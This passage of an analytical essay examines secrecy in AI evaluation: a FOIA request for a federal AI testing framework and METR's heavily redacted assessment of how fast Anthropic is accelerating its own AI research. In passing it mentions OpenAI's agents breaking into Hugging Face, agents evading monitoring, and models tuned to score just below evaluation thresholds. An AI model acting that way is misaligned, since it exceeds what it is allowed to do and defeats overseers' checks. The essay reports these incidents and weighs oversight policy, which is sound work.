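The benchmarks and the framework need different amounts of secrecy. There are good reasons to classify test questions about weapons or hacking. The thresholds are less hazardous, but a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below them. In its request of 7 August, *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), Protect Democracy asks first for the complete text of the framework. It also asks for the names of the participants, the terms they accepted, the legal authority for the programme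 and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not for the test questions or the thresholds.

The selection criteria probably wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. A list of trusted partners might attract hackers who want to steal access to a model, which could justify withholding some names. If the government has already given developers the terms, it also can't easily argue that publication would help them get around the framework.

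Access to a powerful model can be valuable, and secret criteria for granting it also make favouritism hard to detect. In June the Commerce Department issued a directive that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide within ninety minutes. According to the complaint, the government at first allowed only trusted partners to access Mythos 5, and it has not disclosed who they were or how it chose them. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. A company left out during those weeks couldn't tell whether it had failed a security check or had never been considered.

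The secrecy also makes evaluators' work harder. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and two outside organisations published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Protect Democracy says that evaluators now working on the problem can't find out whether the government tests for it, so they may duplicate its work or leave a gap that they assume it has filled. Protect Democracy is a plaintiff, though, and the government may have undisclosed reasons for the secrecy.

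The group sued on 1 September and received the first records about two weeks later. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages with nearly everything of substance redacted. The pages showed that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions, but not how the government decides that a model is too dangerous to release. Protect Democracy's lawyer told Marcus that she expected to agree soon on a schedule for releasing more records.

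## Publishing a finding while redacting its evidence

Readers could learn from the government's 132 pages who had discussed the testing framework, but not what was in it. By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, gives clear conclusions about how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

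Outsiders can hardly study this subject without a company's help, because the newest models and most of the research are private. METR worries that if AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, extreme and risky abilities could appear suddenly.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR accepted no payment. Anthropic gave it free access to Claude, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

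In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of the data it could see. This included test scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for training, headcount, the amount of code written, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews avoided some topics for the same reason.

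Two Anthropic researchers met METR's staff frequently, collected data for them and commented on their analysis. METR believes these two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. Their help was valuable, but it meant METR learned to interpret the data partly from employees of the company it was assessing. At the end, METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic decided what to remove from the public version.

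### Twice the earlier rate

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most METR staff on the project held this view, but they disagreed about some of it.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. METR estimates that since October 2025 the index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the index had been gaining 10 points a year, for example, it would now be gaining 19. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 in its model card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't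 released. METR's report identifies three of these only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October, as described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, or because its models are less tuned to standard tests than other companies' models.

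METR also lists reasons it could be wrong in either direction. The index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, so the acceleration may look larger than it is. But the index has also sometimes understated how much models' practical effects were growing.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that it does little research entirely by itself, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

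In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them, and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. For example, if a bakery spends half the day shaping loaves and half baking them, and its bakers learn to shape 12 times faster, the bakery will work only about 1.8 times as fast, because baking takes as long as before.

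### What Anthropic removed

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR had set out these terms on 14 October in a statement of its approach to risk assessment. The published report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR says that this table and notes elsewhere in the report cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

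Other statements by METR and Anthropic show roughly where the line fell:

| Subject | What the public can read | What Anthropic kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of improvement | The figure of 1.9, its interval and the effect of other analysis choices | More detailed estimates of the acceleration |
| Causes | AI accounts for most of it, and training computation does not explain it | Exactly what is driving the speedup |
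| Obstacles to further progress | METR saw no significant ones for the next 12 months | The analysis of each possible obstacle |
| METR's access | A summary list of the data | The detailed description of the data |

METR says the report lacks "transparency of evidence", which readers have when they can judge the evidence themselves, compare it with other evidence and reach their own conclusions. As a result, METR says, the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for such an important question. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces METR's text in German.

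The loss is greatest for the third row of the table. METR looked for anything that might stop progress in the coming year, such as a shortage of data, of computing power for training or experiments, or of new ideas for algorithms. It found no significant obstacle, but its view of several possible obstacles changed more than once as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in the result. An outside expert on computer chips or training data might be able to tell which of METR's views was right, but can't see the analysis. Readers can examine how the figure of 1.9 changes under different assumptions, but they can't do the same for the claim about obstacles, which matters more for predicting progress in the coming year.

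Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that its full case is stronger than the part it was allowed to publish. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. A sceptic who read all 100 pages might therefore be less convinced.

### How METR's agreements have changed

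METR conducted its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude entirely under non-disclosure agreements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that the team had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and warns readers not to call the work an audit.

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 with some material redacted, and Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in a reply on the forum LessWrong. They included details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato said that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions.

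In early 2026 METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers, and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could release, but they had "no editorial control", according to a METR statement quoted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what it explicitly notes.

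At least one earlier METR assessment therefore also had redactions, but those in the November 2026 assessment mattered much more, probably in part because of its subject. METR can describe how an agent evaded a monitoring system without explaining how the company trained the agent, but it is harder to show why a company's research has become faster without describing the research.

### The public and private August reports

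METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic had told the public with what the company had written privately. On 14 August, Anthropic published a risk report, which ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes as 186 pages long. In it, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low, though less confidently than before, because its best tests had become too easy for the models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the company's view that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

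METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

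Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, because its best estimate was below 2. The sourdough company could mislead people in the same way. Suppose it privately estimates its model's accuracy at 67%, against 68% for professional bakers, and thinks the model may be better than the bakers. It could truthfully announce that its best estimate puts the model below professional level. Most readers would imagine a much larger gap, and few would guess that the company thought there might be no gap.

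METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The understatement mattered for Anthropic's own safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold.

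"Twice as fast" can also mean two different things, which makes the August statement hard to compare with METR's October estimate. Anthropic was comparing its speed with what it would be without AI, while METR was comparing it with Anthropic's own earlier speed. If the company is improving at *a* times its earlier rate, and AI accounts for a share *s* of the increase, then AI makes it faster by a factor of about

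*a* / (1 + (1 − *s*)(*a* − 1)).

This treats AI's contribution in the earlier period as negligible. With METR's central figures, *a* = 2 and *s* = 0.8, the result is about 1.7, less than a doubling. At the ends of METR's range for *a*, 1.3 and 3, it is 1.2 and 2.1. These figures come from guesses and apply to October, so they can't settle whether Anthropic was right in August. But a reader could accept METR's estimate and still think that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research.

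Even so, Anthropic had little reason to leave out the caveat. A competitor can't learn how to speed up research from a statement that the speedup may exceed 2, especially when Anthropic has already said it is significant and less than 2. The caveat would have helped readers a great deal by showing them how close to 2 Anthropic thought the speedup was.

In May, METR (2026) had found a different weakness in Anthropic's previous report, published in February. METR judged that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The report also depended substantially on private evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence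 out. A reader who knew only that METR had reviewed the report might have assumed that METR had examined this too.

### McCandlish's defence and the critics

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, responded to METR's report the day it appeared, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. But he argued that it would be wrong to reveal exactly what was driving the speedup, because the information was commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

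The roadmap argument is reasonable for some of the evidence. An explanation of why research has become faster is closer to a training method than to a test result. Other developers already suspected that AI could speed up their work, but if they knew which experiments had benefited most, or which expected obstacle had turned out not to matter, they could reassign staff and chips accordingly. In Bostrom's terms, the published conclusion already creates an idea hazard, and publishing the redacted analysis might add a data hazard.

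It is harder to tell how much of the redacted material this covers. Safety and commercial interest both favour hiding the causes of the speedup, and McCandlish gave both reasons together, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Anthropic was also about to go public, and investors may like to hear that a company is improving twice as fast. OpenAI judged the balance differently and published its pretraining losses 17 days later.

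Brinsa objects that the public was given the conclusion without the evidence. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks this report is better than none. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. That would get the evidence to people who can act on it, and competitors wouldn't see it if Congress kept it confidential. A subpoena might also make the next company less willing to give METR access, since METR could see the data only because Anthropic had agreed to show it.

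Mowshowitz was surprised that the conclusion surprised so many people, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing. This reaction shows what METR added despite the redactions. Many readers discount a company's claims about its own progress, and some changed their minds when an outside group said it had seen the data and agreed.

McCandlish said that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons of the redactions. He also promised that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis of how fast its AI was progressing, including where it stood against its safety policy. That analysis could include some of the missing data, but it couldn't replace an independent check, because Anthropic would choose both what to measure and what to show.

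### What would make a redacted finding credible

Readers who can't check the evidence have to judge the evaluator instead. METR is fairly independent. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for this work, and donors pay its costs. But METR depends on companies for access, and a company that dislikes one report can refuse to take part in another. The best evidence of its independence is that it publicly criticised Anthropic, whose cooperation it still needed, for understating the acceleration in August.

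The right to describe redactions is also essential. Without it, readers would have assumed that the public report contained METR's main evidence. The right is less useful when describing a redaction would reveal the secret, which made some redactions hard for METR to describe clearly. It also doesn't stop a company from redacting more than it needs to. Excessive redactions would be harder to hide if the company had to give a separate reason for each one and say whether that reason was safety or commercial interest.

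A company's control over an evaluator's conclusions is a bigger danger than its control over the evidence. METR could freely state its main conclusions about Anthropic, but OpenAI could legally have blocked some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. If a company can block conclusions, readers can't rely on a reassuring report, because an alarming one might never have been published. An agreement should guarantee, before the work begins, that the evaluator can publish its overall verdict, whatever it is.

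A second reviewer could read both versions and tell the public whether the conclusions follow from the full evidence and whether each redaction was justified. METR did this in October 2025 for Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude might sabotage the company's work, and found the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). Another organisation could do the same for METR's own report.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can request an external review of the company's risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not requested one for the August report and recommends that it do so next time.

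Adding a second reviewer creates another place from which secrets can leak. METR's *Updates* reports two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's computer systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a company will reasonably want few organisations to hold its research plans. A second reviewer may also repeat the first one's mistakes if it uses the same data and hears the same explanations from the same two researchers. It would be a better check if it analysed the raw data before reading METR's report.

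Delayed release would eventually let everyone check the evidence. Anthropic could agree to publish the redacted passages after a fixed period, except any that a reviewer found were still dangerous. METR could meanwhile publish a cryptographic hash of the full report, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, so that readers could later confirm they had the original. Evaluators would also take more care over their judgements if they knew outsiders would later examine them.

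The delay would have to be short for the evidence to be useful. If Anthropic is making two years of progress in one, evidence that is 12 months old will be as dated as two-year-old evidence used to be. This makes late publication safer, because competitors will probably have found many of the same methods by then. But governments would see the evidence only after making most of the decisions it could have informed.

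Evaluators can also look for supporting evidence that doesn't need to be redacted. Two weeks after the Anthropic report, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses tests of public models. Other researchers can test the same models themselves, but they can't check the most important part of METR's case this way, because it depends on models that only Anthropic has. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at the released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

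Predictions are an easier way to test an evaluator's judgement. METR's finding that nothing significant stands in the way of progress for 12 months is close to a forecast, and by late 2027 the public will have some idea whether it was right. It would be a better test if METR had stated how fast it expected Anthropic's index to rise and how confident it was. An evaluator could publish a forecast like that without revealing its reasons, and after a few of them readers would know how far to trust its judgement about evidence they can't see.
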